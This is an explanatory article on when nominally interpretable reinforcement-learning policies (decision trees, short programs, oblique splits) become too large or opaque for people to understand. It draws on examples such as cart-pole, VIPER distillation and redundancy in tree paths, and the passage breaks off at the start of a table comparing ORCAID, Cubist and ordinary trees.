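# When nominally interpretable policies stop being humanly understandable

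## What makes a policy count as interpretable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Then the state changes and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions.

Many of the best-performing policies are neural networks, whose thousands or millions of numerical weights nobody can read as instructions. For uses such as medicine, where someone has to answer for the decisions, researchers also build policies in other forms, mainly decision trees and short programs. They commonly call these policies interpretable, usually because of the type of model. But whether a person can follow, predict or check a particular tree or program depends on much more than its type.

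### One task, four policies

In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard simulated exercise, a pole is attached by a free hinge to a cart that runs along a frictionless track. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle from the vertical, and its angular velocity. The only two actions are pushing the cart left and pushing it right. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart leaves the display, or after 500 steps, so the maximum score is 500.

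Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and can make later rewards count for less. Here, maximising this sum means keeping the pole up for as long as possible. Pushing the cart to the left swings the pole to the right, so to catch a falling pole, the policy must drive the cart towards the side the pole leans to.

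A decision tree policy runs a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the state and ends at a leaf that specifies an action. If each test uses a single number, the splits are axis-aligned. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained such a tree with four leaves that balances the pole, and they explain it path by path. The tree pushes left if the pole leans left and is turning left, pushes right if it leans right and is turning right, and pushes towards the lean if the pole leans one way and is turning the other. These rules are easy to remember, but under them the tree always pushes towards the lean, so the test on turning would change nothing. Vos and Verwer describe the two halves of the tree as only "almost equal", so any benefit from testing the direction of turning must come from small differences between thresholds, which their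 explanation omits.

A linear rule combines the same two numbers in one sum. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal et al., 2020) cites a solution from a public leaderboard that pushes right if 3θ + θ̇ > 0 and left otherwise, where θ is the angle in radians and θ̇ the angular velocity. Suppose the pole leans right by 0.02 radians but is swinging back left at 0.1 radians per second. The sum is 0.06 − 0.1 = −0.04, so the rule pushes left, away from the lean, and slows the swing. Dividing the sum by three gives θ + θ̇/3, which is the angle the pole will have in a third of a second if it keeps turning at its present speed. The rule pushes the cart toward the side where the pole would then be leaning.

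A programmatic policy is a policy written as code. *LangProp* (2024), which describes a framework for improving code written by a language model, includes two Python programs for the task. The earlier one pushes the cart in the direction the pole is leaning once the angle reaches 0.1 radians. Below that it returns action 0, which pushes the cart left, although the comment beside it reads "take no action". Every episode starts with the pole within 0.05 radians of upright, so the program pushes the cart left until the pole is already falling, and its mean score is 9.9. The improved program sets four constants, computes one signal for the pole and one for the cart, compares them, and scores 500. Both programs are short and commented, but a reader who trusts the comments will misread the one that fails.

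The neural network that Vos and Verwer used for comparison passes the state through two layers of 64 artificial neurons. With one output per action, it has 4,610 adjustable numbers, none of them labeled. It performed no better than the trees here. Over three training runs, the networks averaged 492.62, and the directly trained trees, which had at most 16 leaves, averaged 493.75.

Trees and programs like these come from one of two procedures. One of them, distillation, trains a network and then fits a simpler model to imitate its actions. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The network plays, and a dataset records each state with the action the network chose. The simpler model is fitted to that data and then plays. Each state it reaches is added to the dataset with the action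 the network would have taken there, and the model is fitted again. (VIPER, a prominent algorithm of this type, gives extra weight to states where a bad action would do more harm.) *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) notes a drawback of distillation, which is that the tree can grow large by copying needless intricacies of the network.

Direct training optimises the tree for reward, without a network to imitate. This is hard because a tree's output jumps when a threshold moves, and the usual gradient methods need the output to change smoothly. Vos and Verwer get around this by regrowing the tree each round to fit targets derived from a gradient. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, tried another direct method on a four-cell grid where a perfect tree needs only one test. A standard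 learning algorithm found that tree 3% of the time, but solved the grid 50% of the time when the policy did not have to be a tree. They recommend focusing research on imitation, or on trees with a structure fixed in advance.

### Lipton's three notions

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three things people might mean by a transparent model. Researchers still use his list, for instance in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

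Simulatability means a person can contemplate the entire model at once or, more practically, can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in reasonable time. Decomposability means each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, however simple it is.

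Lipton defines algorithmic transparency as a property of the training procedure. For example, training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there was no such guarantee for deep networks when he was writing. Others have since used the term differently. Topin and colleagues use it to mean that a machine can verify trees, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies it to any model whose computation from input to output is open to scrutiny. The term is therefore of little use without a definition. The other two notions are more useful to someone reading a finished policy.

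Simulatability divides further, because a model's size can grow much faster than the effort of computing one output. A binary tree with ten tests on every path has 1,024 leaves. A person can find a single action by checking ten tests, but understanding the whole policy requires reading all 1,023 tests and relating them to one another. In an ordinary network, both tasks involve every weight, because every weight is used to compute every action.

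| Policy | To compute one action | To take in the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Four-leaf cart-pole tree | 2 tests | 3 tests, 4 leaves |
| Linear cart-pole rule | 1 weighted sum | the same sum |
| Full tree of depth 10 | 10 tests | 1,023 tests, 1,024 leaves |
| Network with two layers of 64 | 4,480 multiplications | 4,610 parameters |

Researchers limit a tree's depth mostly so that a person can compute a single action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), which distils a pole-balancing network into a tree, justifies its cap on depth as a bound on the longest path an auditor must trace. This helps an auditor check a single decision, but every extra level allowed can double the number of leaves.

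Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough rule list could be less transparent than a compact network. Lipton argued this without an experiment, and was discussing models that label separate examples, expressly leaving reinforcement learning aside. Policies raise a further difficulty, because each action changes the next state. A reader can work out any single action of the failing *LangProp* program in seconds, but has to run the rule and the physics together to see that the pole will fall within about ten steps.

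### The case for trees and programs

Still, these model classes have their reputation for good reason, since their tests are explicit. A person who disputes a decision can trace the tree from root to leaf to find the comparison that settled it. Kohler and colleagues give this reason in their 2026 paper for preferring trees in medicine. Topin and colleagues add that trees show which inputs matter and let a user ask what would have happened if an input had been different.

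The strongest argument, from Rudin (2018) in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is about faithfulness. People often explain an opaque model by building a second, simpler one. Rudin argues that this explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original model, the original would be unnecessary. Even an explanation that matches nearly all of the model's predictions can misdescribe how the model makes them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses. An explanation that cites race could then reproduce the predictions well even though the model never used race. A model that is interpretable in itself doesn't need a separate explanation, because its own workings explain its predictions.

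Rudin also rejects the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate. Three short rules based on little more than age and past offences predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that is widely used in American courts and needs more than 130 inputs.

By Rudin's argument, a distilled tree counts as an interpretable policy only if the tree itself chooses the actions. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the tree is the kind of second model Rudin warns against. Ding and colleagues found that trees trained to imitate the same behaviour under the same settings differed in structure and in which inputs were important, and concluded that such imitations are unsuitable for interpreting the original agent.

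Even where Rudin's argument fully applies, it shows only that a model is faithful, not that anyone can understand it. A tree with ten thousand nodes represents its own decisions exactly but may be too large for a person to follow. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability varies with the domain, and that for tables of meaningful data it usually requires sparsity because people can handle only about seven items at once. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of a tree as one constraint among many, and caution that a model that meets such constraints may still not be interpretable enough to use.

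### From the model class to the reader

It is doubtful that a person can understand a policy just because it is a tree and trees are considered interpretable. Few researchers would defend this inference in those words, but in their 2025 comparison of policy classes, Kohler and colleagues find it in the literature. For example, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that small trees with weighted-sum tests can solve a class of mazes, and conclude that interpretability need not reduce performance there. Kohler and colleagues ask how Mansour and colleagues know that such trees are interpretable. Topin and colleagues are more careful, calling a tree simulatable if it is small enough and decomposable if its inputs are interpretable. A person may be unable to understand a tree because of its size, the form of its tests, or the meaning of its inputs.

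Even fairly small policies can be hard to interpret. In a harder version of cart-pole, the pole starts out hanging down and the agent must first swing it up. The tree that Vos and Verwer display for this task has 29 nodes, and they concede that it might be too large to interpret completely. They explain the branches for a cart far to the left or right, but don't analyse the branch for a cart near the centre, which gets the pole upright. Near-optimal scores required at least 64 leaves. Programs also become complicated, even on the easier, standard version of cart-pole. The best one in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) predicts the pole's next angle, multiplies one weight by 1.8 if the fall is speeding up, favours repeating the last push, and has special corrections for large angles and for a cart far off centre.

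The form of the tests matters because a test on a weighted sum, called an oblique split, can be easy to compute but hard to understand. The cart-pole sum happened to have a physical meaning, but the sums in a linear policy for Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* are harder to interpret. In this task, a car in a valley must build up speed to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, and the state is its position x and velocity v. The policy, printed by Kohler and colleagues, picks the action with the highest score. The score for accelerating left is 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575, the score for accelerating right is −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054, and a third formula gives the score for coasting. For a car at rest at x = −0.5, left scores 0.09, right scores 0.44 and coasting is negative, so the car accelerates right. Even with only two inputs, a reader who wants to understand the strategy has to subtract one formula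 from the other to find that right beats left when 39.07v exceeds 1.73x + 0.52, which means, roughly, that the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

A policy can be easy to read but hard to understand because the meaning of its inputs is unclear. *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients* (2019) balances the cart-pole with a linear controller, a one-line program over position, angle and their rates of change. A neural network computes those four numbers from images, so a reader who understands the program must still trust that the number it uses as the angle is the angle. Raw measurements can be just as opaque. For *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the author trained a decision tree of depth 3 to recognise digits from the brightness of 784 pixels. It reached 50% accuracy, and the author could not tell why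 the tree split on those pixels. The tree has at most seven tests, each on a single input, so neither its size nor the form of its tests can explain the difficulty.

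## When is a decision tree too large to understand?

A full decision tree of depth 12 has 4,095 tests and 4,096 leaves, but a person needs only 12 comparisons to find the action for one state. If we assume each comparison takes ten seconds, finding that action takes two minutes. Reading every test once at that rate would take more than eleven hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the tests combine.

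Some questions require reading much of the tree. Suppose the tree drives a small vehicle, and an inspector asks whether it ever accelerates near an obstacle. The inspector has to find the leaves marked "accelerate" and check whether the tests above each one rule out a nearby obstacle. If even one leaf lacks such tests, the answer is yes, at least for some combination of inputs. The inspector can answer no only after checking all of those leaves. If the tree tests the distance to the obstacle only near the bottom, or leaves it out of some paths, the search can involve every leaf. If the root tested distance, the inspector could skip the side of the tree that handles distant obstacles.

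Researchers report a tree's size as its depth, its number of leaves or its number of nodes. Nodes include both tests and leaves. A tree of yes-or-no tests always has one more leaf than it has tests, so one with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves.

### How VIPER builds a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted policies whose properties a machine could prove, so they valued small trees mainly for being quicker to verify. VIPER runs the distillation loop described earlier, in which the network plays the first round, the latest tree plays each later one, and the network labels every state they reach. In each round, VIPER weights every state gathered so far by how bad a mistake there would be. It then samples a training set in proportion to these weights and fits the next tree to it with CART, a standard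 algorithm that repeatedly chooses the split that best separates the labels. At the end, it keeps the best tree from any round.

The weight is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all available actions. Q(s, a) is the total reward the network would collect from state s if action a came first, and V(s) is the total if the network chose the first action too. Suppose a cart-pole network would collect 200 more points from either of two states. In one, the pole is upright and the wrong push loses one point, so the weight is 200 − 199 = 1. In the other, the pole is about to fall and the wrong push ends the episode after 5 more points, so the weight is 200 − 5 = 195. Each draw is then 195 times as likely to pick the dangerous state, so mistakes there count more when the tree is trained.

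The tree plays from the second round on because its mistakes lead to states the network would never have reached. Without those states in the data, the tree would have no examples of how to recover.

### Why imitation produces large trees

This procedure does not penalise size, so unless someone sets a limit, CART keeps splitting as long as a split separates the labels slightly better. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) used a similar form of distillation with a limit of 1,024 leaves. On cart-pole, the tree grew much larger than necessary when they allowed it to. They also had to merge neighbouring leaves that named the same action, and they suspect that these arose because the fitting step does not penalise unnecessary splits. CART can make such a split when, for example, the network pushes left in 99% of the training states on one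 side and 80% on the other. The split separates the labels slightly better, but both leaves still name "left" as the action.

Axis-aligned tests also suit some policies badly. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a square grid with exits on the left and right, where the best policy goes left below the diagonal and right above it. A tree can divide the grid only with horizontal and vertical lines, so it follows the diagonal in steps. VIPER's tree needed 9 nodes for a 5-by-5 grid and 21 for a 10-by-10 grid, although the rule stayed the same. A network can easily represent slanted boundaries, but a tree that copies the network may need many tests for each boundary.

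Limiting a tree's size does not remove the problem. *SPOT* (2025) notes that a small tree will struggle to imitate a policy that is too complex for it. According to *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), such a tree can perform poorly because it uses its limited capacity ineffectively. It may use leaves to copy distinctions that hardly affect the reward, even when a simpler policy would have done well.

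An example from Bastani and colleagues shows that a policy can imitate the best policy closely and still earn no reward. An agent stands in a corridor with a large prize through a side exit near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The best policy walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at the exit, but earns nothing. Always walking right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing with the best policy almost everywhere, and a tree can represent it without any tests. Fitting a tree to the best policy's labels would not favor this simple policy.

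### How large the trees get

Weighting the states does help keep trees small. Bastani and colleagues tested this in Atari *Pong*, where the score is the points won minus the points lost, up to 21. They gave the trees the positions and movements of the ball and paddle instead of the raw image, and compared VIPER with DAgger, which uses the same kind of loop without the weights. For a score of 20, VIPER needed a tree of 127 nodes and DAgger one of 3,459. For a perfect 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes, about six times as many as for 20, and DAgger needed 7,967.

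The table below adds their other tasks and some of the larger trees from Ringer and Tokic. In half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner has to move forward as fast as it can. Walker2d is a similar walking task. The reading times again assume ten seconds per test.

| Task and source | Nodes | Tests | Time to read once | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right (Bastani and colleagues) | 3 | 1 | 10 seconds | 200 | 200 |
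| Simplified Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | 31 | 15 | 2.5 minutes | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong, VIPER (Bastani and colleagues) | 769 | 384 | 64 minutes | 21 | 21 |
| Atari Pong, DAgger (Bastani and colleagues) | 7,967 | 3,983 | 11 hours | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (Bastani and colleagues) | 9,757 | 4,878 | 13.5 hours | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Half-cheetah (Ringer and Tokic) | up to 2,047 | up to 1,023 | up to 2.8 hours | 5,023 | 8,898 |
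| Walker2d (Ringer and Tokic) | up to 2,047 | up to 1,023 | up to 2.8 hours | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The half-cheetah tree with 9,757 nodes nearly matched its network, while the smaller one earned just over half its network's reward. The two teams started from different networks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Ringer and Tokic also think the limit on leaves probably explains the smaller tree's shortfall. Their trees lost little on easier tasks. In Mountain Car, the tree scored −102 against the network's −101, and it never grew beyond 340 leaves even with a limit of 2,048.

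In cart-pole, the size of a tree can be only loosely related to the difficulty of the task. A tree with a single test was enough for the version in which the cart also moves right and an episode lasts 200 steps. For the ordinary 200-step version, the VIPER tree that Vasic and colleagues selected as best had a depth of 6, earned the maximum reward, and chose the network's action about 97% of the time. A reader who saw only a large cart-pole tree might well conclude that balancing a pole takes hundreds of rules.

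Vasic and colleagues also increased the permitted depth on each task until VIPER's trees stopped improving in reward or in agreement with the network. The trees stopped improving at depth 8 for cart-pole, 12 for Mountain Car, 15 for Acrobot (a two-link arm that has to swing itself up), 20 for Lunar Lander and 30 for Pong. A tree of depth 30 can require 30 comparisons for one action, which would take five minutes at the assumed pace. Bastani and colleagues had already reached a perfect Pong score with trees no deeper than 16, so some of the extra depth may have improved agreement with the network rather than reward.

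Vasic and colleagues suggest in passing that a person can easily simulate and understand a tree-based model if it is small, for example with a depth of at most 10, and has few inputs. The claim about simulation is plausible for a single decision, but a reader who follows one path learns nothing about the others.

The trees that researchers print and explain in full are far smaller. The cart-pole tree that Vos and Verwer explained path by path has 7 nodes, and they doubted that anyone could completely interpret their 29-node tree for the swing-up task. VIPER's Pong tree is about 27 times the size of that second tree. Some researchers print only the top of a larger tree. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distils policies for Atari games and other tasks into trees and prints them cut to depth three, but the scores it reports for reward and for agreement with the network belong to the full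 trees. *Ms. Pac-Man*, one of the games, has nine actions, and a tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so the printed tree leaves out at least one action. The printed tree is a simplified model of the policy, with the same risk of error that Rudin saw in explanations of black boxes.

### Is one path a good explanation?

The path to a single decision may be short even in a large tree, and people often treat that path as the explanation. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) argue in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that the path is often a poor explanation because it contains tests unnecessary for the decision.

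Their argument depends on the idea of a sufficient reason. A set of inputs is sufficient for the action a policy chooses in a state if fixing those inputs at their current values guarantees that action, whatever values the other inputs take. The set is a sufficient reason if leaving out any one of its inputs would also lose the guarantee. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, calls this an abductive explanation and writes the guarantee as a formula. For a policy π, a state v and a set of inputs S, the set is sufficient if every state x that agrees with v on S has π(x) = π(v).

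Izza and colleagues keep the tests along a tree path instead of the exact values. "Speed is at most 3" is more informative than "speed is 2.4" because it covers every state with a speed of 3 or less.

The smallest example of a path with a redundant test comes from the function f = x₁ OR x₂, which *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) works through. Let x₁ mean that there is an obstacle ahead, x₂ that the traffic light is red, and f = 1 that the vehicle brakes. The tree first tests for an obstacle, and the vehicle brakes if there is one. Otherwise, the tree tests the light, and the vehicle brakes only if it is red. On a clear road with a red light, the path is "no obstacle, red light, so brake". The red light is enough to make the vehicle brake, since f(0, 1) and f(1, 1) are both 1, but the clear road is not, since f(0, 0) = 0. The red light is therefore the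 only sufficient reason, and the obstacle test is redundant on this path. Someone who takes the path as the explanation could think that the vehicle brakes partly because the road is clear.

The tree as a whole has no wasted test, because it needs both questions to cover all four cases. Asking about the light first would only move the redundancy to the path for an obstacle at a green light.

Izza and colleagues prove that a path can contain as many redundant tests as the number of inputs allows. Their example is a tree that computes x₁ OR x₂ OR … OR xₘ exactly. Whichever input the tree tests first, a 1 settles the answer, and a 0 leaves the same problem with one fewer input. One path therefore has m − 1 zeros followed by a 1. That final 1 is enough to determine the answer, so with 12 inputs, 11 of the path's 12 tests are redundant. This happens whatever order the inputs are tested in, so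 even the smallest possible tree has such a path.

They also show that a tree is free of redundancy only if every one of its paths is a sufficient reason. This condition is hard to meet because sufficient reasons often overlap, while the paths of a tree never do. For example, when there is an obstacle ahead and the light is red, either fact alone is enough to make the vehicle brake, but that state follows only one path through the tree.

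Izza and colleagues measured how common redundancy is by training trees on dozens of public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI is designed to produce interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to depth 6. ITI, an older program, grew deeper ones. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant input, but the share varied widely between datasets. In Interpretable AI's tree for the *car* dataset, 86% of the 22 paths contained redundant inputs, and on those paths an average of 45% of the inputs were redundant. Its tree for *pendigits* had 61 paths and no redundancy.

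Small trees had redundant paths too. Izza and colleagues examined 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, some with only three leaves, and found at least one redundant path in each. They also found redundant paths in trees from algorithms that search for the best sparse tree. One of these, for the COMPAS rearrest data, had nine nodes and five paths, three of which were redundant.

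The difference looks large in very deep trees. In one tree with 9,969 nodes, a path of 48 tests was reduced to a reason with nine inputs. Part of this gap comes from how the two are counted, because a deep tree can test the same input many times along a path, while a reason lists it once. For instance, the *adult* dataset has 12 inputs, but paths in its ITI tree have up to 16 tests.

These trees all classify separate examples, and none is a policy. The proof also applies to policy trees, because they too assign a label to each combination of inputs. The percentages may be different for policies, since they depend on the data and training method. Izza and colleagues also say their argument depends on equating interpretability with short explanations. They measured the length of explanations but did not test whether people understood shorter ones better.

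The same authors offer a practical fix, a program that removes the redundant tests in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the tree. The program takes the inputs on the path one at a time, lets each take any value, and searches the tree for a leaf with a different action that has now become reachable. If it finds one, it keeps the input in the explanation. Otherwise, it drops the input. In the braking example, freeing the obstacle input changes nothing as long as the light stays red, so the program drops it. Freeing the light as well would make the leaf that doesn't brake reachable, so the light stays. In the experiments, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. The resulting explanation contains no unnecessary inputs, but it may not be the shortest one. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method does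 it efficiently for every tree.

Dropping tests from the explanation of a decision makes the explanation shorter, but those tests must stay in the tree because other states depend on them. A tree with 4,096 leaves still has 4,096 paths to explain, even if each explanation is shorter.

A short reason can also be harder to check by hand than the path it came from. To check a path, a person follows its tests to the leaf. To check that a red light alone is enough to determine the action, they have to make sure that no leaf with a different action can be reached when the light is red, which could mean searching most of a large tree. A reader who doesn't do this search has to trust the program that produced the reason.

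### Why there is no universal limit on nodes

It is hard to set a maximum number of nodes for a readable tree, say 30 or 100, partly because trees of the same size can have very different shapes. A balanced tree with 15 tests has four tests on every path and 16 separate cases to learn. A tree for "sound the siren if any of these 15 alarms is on" also has 15 tests, but they form a single chain, and the longest path includes all of them. The chain takes longer to follow in the worst case, but a person can understand the whole policy from one sentence.

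Repeated subtrees inflate the count in a similar way. Izza and colleagues discuss a function that takes pairs of inputs and outputs 1 if both inputs in at least one pair are 1. With two pairs, their tree has six tests for four inputs, because the tests for the second pair must appear in two places. With 11 pairs, a tree built the same way has 4,094 tests, one fewer than the full tree of depth 12. Someone who notices the repetition needs to learn only the 11 pairs, but it can be hard to notice. An ordinary tree diagram doesn't mark the copies, and in a distilled tree, branches that do nearly the same thing may have slightly different thresholds.

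The reader's knowledge also matters. An engineer who works with a machine every day may recognise a group of 20 tests as a familiar safety check, while a newcomer has to read them one by one. Ringer and Tokic measure interpretability by the number of leaves, but they concede that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one, and that only studies with people could settle how well the measure works.

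Finally, the limit depends on what the reader wants to know. VIPER's Pong tree is small enough to show why the paddle just moved up, since that takes at most 16 tests. But finding out whether the paddle ever moves away from an approaching ball may require reading all 384 tests, which would take over an hour, and then working out how the branches fit together. Reading only the most visited branches would be quicker but risky, because Ringer and Tokic found when pruning their trees that some rarely visited nodes were crucial to the policy's reward.

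## Are a few oblique splits easier to read than many simple ones?

An oblique split tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, is at most a threshold b, written w·x ≤ b. Training determines the weights w and b. If only one weight is nonzero, this is an ordinary axis-aligned split. With two inputs, an oblique split can draw a straight line at any angle.

Suppose a policy has two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1, and should turn left when x + y is at most 1 and right otherwise. One oblique split expresses this exactly. An axis-aligned tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase, as on the grid with two exits. It can cut the square into 25 equal columns with 24 vertical splits, then use another 25 splits to cut each column at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. In each column, two small triangles with legs of 1/50 end up on the wrong side.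 Together they cover 1/2,500 of the square, so over all 25 columns the tree with 49 splits gets 1% of the area wrong. In general, n columns take 2n − 1 splits and leave an error of 1/(4n), so an error of 0.1% takes 499 splits.

The gap in the number of splits widens with more inputs. If the boundary is the plane z = (x + y)/2 in a unit cube, an oblique tree still needs only one split, but an axis-aligned tree needs 577 to approximate the plane with a staircase of 17 × 17 columns and bring the error down to about 1%.

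In practice, the saving depends on finding good weights. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, compared the two kinds of tree on artificial data with curved, slanting boundaries between four classes. With at most 15 tests each, the axis-aligned tree classified 57.1% of new points correctly and the oblique tree 59.8%. An oblique tree with 63 tests reached 91.8%, but they also trained it differently. They replaced each yes-or-no test with a gate that sends a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)) of each point down one branch and the rest down the other, where z is the weighted sum minus the threshold. The output of this "soft" tree changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient methods can adjust them. During training, they lowered T from 1 to 0.01 to turn the gates back into nearly yes-or-no tests.

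### What a weighted sum costs the reader

In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) argues that ordinary splits are intuitive because they divide the data step by step, one variable at a time. Marton's example is a credit-approval tree that refuses anyone who already has a loan, then anyone with a balance below 10,354.5, then anyone aged 26.5 or younger. The bank can tell a refused applicant which test they failed. Suppose one oblique split replaced the last two tests and approved anyone whose balance plus 400 times their age exceeds 21,000. This rule might be more accurate, but it adds money to years, and the total doesn't measure any real quantity.

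The weights are also easy to misread as measures of importance, because they depend on the units of each input. Age has 400 times the weight of the balance here, but going from age 20 to 70 adds only 20,000 to the total, while going from an empty account to a balance of 100,000 adds 100,000. If the bank recorded balances in thousands, the same rule would give the balance a weight of 1,000, making it look more important than age. Designers can avoid this by rescaling every input to run from 0 to 1. The weights are then comparable, but they depend on the highest and lowest values in the data, and the threshold has no unit.

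People tend to read a weight as the effect of changing one input while the others stay the same. In Gymnasium's *Pendulum* task, two of the inputs are the x and y coordinates of the pendulum's free end, which moves in a circle, so x cannot change smoothly while y stays fixed. When inputs are correlated, very different weights can also produce nearly the same behaviour. If two sensors report almost the same temperature, weights of 3 and −2 work almost like weights of 1 and 0. A reader who noticed the −2 might conclude that the policy responds to cold.

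Oblique tests make it harder to see which paths are possible. If an axis-aligned tree tests "speed is at most 0" on a branch where speed is already above 5, the answer is obviously no. Contradictions between several weighted sums are much harder to spot. Moayyedi and Yang use linear programming, an optimisation method, to check whether any input can satisfy all the tests on a path. In their experiments, this removed a substantial number of tests. Without such a check, a reader could spend time interpreting branches that no state can reach.

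The problem is worst with images. Programmers often shrink video game frames to 84 by 84 pixels before giving them to a network. An oblique split on such a frame can have 7,056 weights, and reading them at ten seconds each would take almost 20 hours, even though the tree would count as tiny by its number of nodes. An ordinary split on one pixel makes no more sense, as the digit-recognising tree described earlier shows, but a reader can see that quickly.

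### The link to neural networks

A ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It outputs the result if positive and 0 otherwise. An oblique test therefore determines whether the neuron is on or off.

This makes it possible to rewrite a ReLU network with one layer of neurons as an oblique tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one neuron is on, so each leaf corresponds to a particular set of active neurons. For that set, the network's output is a weighted sum of the active neurons' sums, which simplifies to one linear formula in the original inputs. The leaf stores this formula and is called a linear leaf. For example, the two-neuron network max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x) computes the distance between x and y. A tree can do the same with one test, whether x is greater than y, and the formulas x − y and y − x in its leaves.

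Deeper networks can be translated into trees the same way. Once the tree has determined which first-layer neurons are on, the input to each second-layer neuron is a linear function of the network's inputs, so checking whether that neuron is on is another oblique test. If the network chooses between two actions, one more test at the end determines which output is higher. Translating a tree into a ReLU network is only approximate, because the network's output can't jump at a boundary as a tree's can, but the network can replace the jump with a ramp as steep as needed.

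There is therefore no sharp line between oblique trees and ReLU networks. If the cart-pole network with two layers of 64 neurons used ReLUs, an equivalent tree would have up to 129 tests on a path and nominally 2¹²⁸ combinations of neurons being on or off, most of them impossible. With four inputs, the first layer can divide the states into at most 679,121 regions, although the second layer can divide them further. This tree would be unreadable, but it belongs to the same model class as a tree with one oblique split.

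A person can compute an action from a small oblique tree by following one short path. The tree built from a network loses this advantage because every path has to determine the state of the neurons. The individual tests look the same in both trees. Moayyedi and Yang even implement their soft tree's tests as one layer of a neural network, with one neuron for each test.

### A small tree exists, but can anyone read it?

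Some mathematical results guarantee that an oblique tree can represent a good policy. *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees* (Ren, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first action. The resulting policy divides the states into finitely many regions with flat boundaries and uses one linear formula in each. An oblique tree can reproduce this policy exactly by using the boundaries as its tests and the formulas as its leaves.

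The proof guarantees only that the tree's depth is finite, so the tree could still be enormous. Ren and colleagues note that the computation and storage required for the regions grow exponentially with the number of steps planned and the number of state variables. They also note that several different trees can represent the same policy, so two inspectors given different trees for one controller could describe its strategy differently and both be right.

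The maze theorem by Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin is stronger because it guarantees that a small tree exists. But Kohler and colleagues' objection still applies, because a theorem about size cannot show that people understand weighted sums. Training may also fail to find the tree, as it usually did on the four-cell grid described earlier. Oblique tests are also unusually easy to read in a flat maze, since a reader can draw each one as a line on the floor plan if the two inputs are coordinates in the same unit. A reader can't do this for a tree of the same size whose tests combine joint angles and speeds.

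### ORCAID and the parameter count

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) distils networks into oblique rules for tasks where the action is a continuous number, such as the torque of a motor. A tree with a constant in each leaf can output only as many different actions as it has leaves, so ORCAID puts a linear function in each leaf instead.

ORCAID searches for each split in three stages. It first draws random boundaries through sampled states, fits one linear formula to the network's actions on each side of each boundary, and measures the formulas' error. If the best boundary isn't accurate enough, ORCAID refines it by repeatedly mutating and recombining candidate weights. Finally, it simplifies the boundary by backward elimination, removing inputs when doing so barely increases the error. Once the tree is complete, ORCAID merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula.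 For a version of Mountain Car with continuous acceleration, this produced two rules that performed as well as the network.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure interpretability by model size, counting the non-zero weights in the tests, the tests that define each region and the non-zero numbers in the leaf formulas. The two Mountain Car rules have a size of 16. The table compares ORCAID with ordinary trees that have constant leaves and with Cubist, an older program that combines single-input tests with linear formulas. The percentages are rewards relative to the original network's, averaged over nine runs.

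| Task | ORCAID: reward, size | Cubist: reward, size | Ordinary tree: reward, size |
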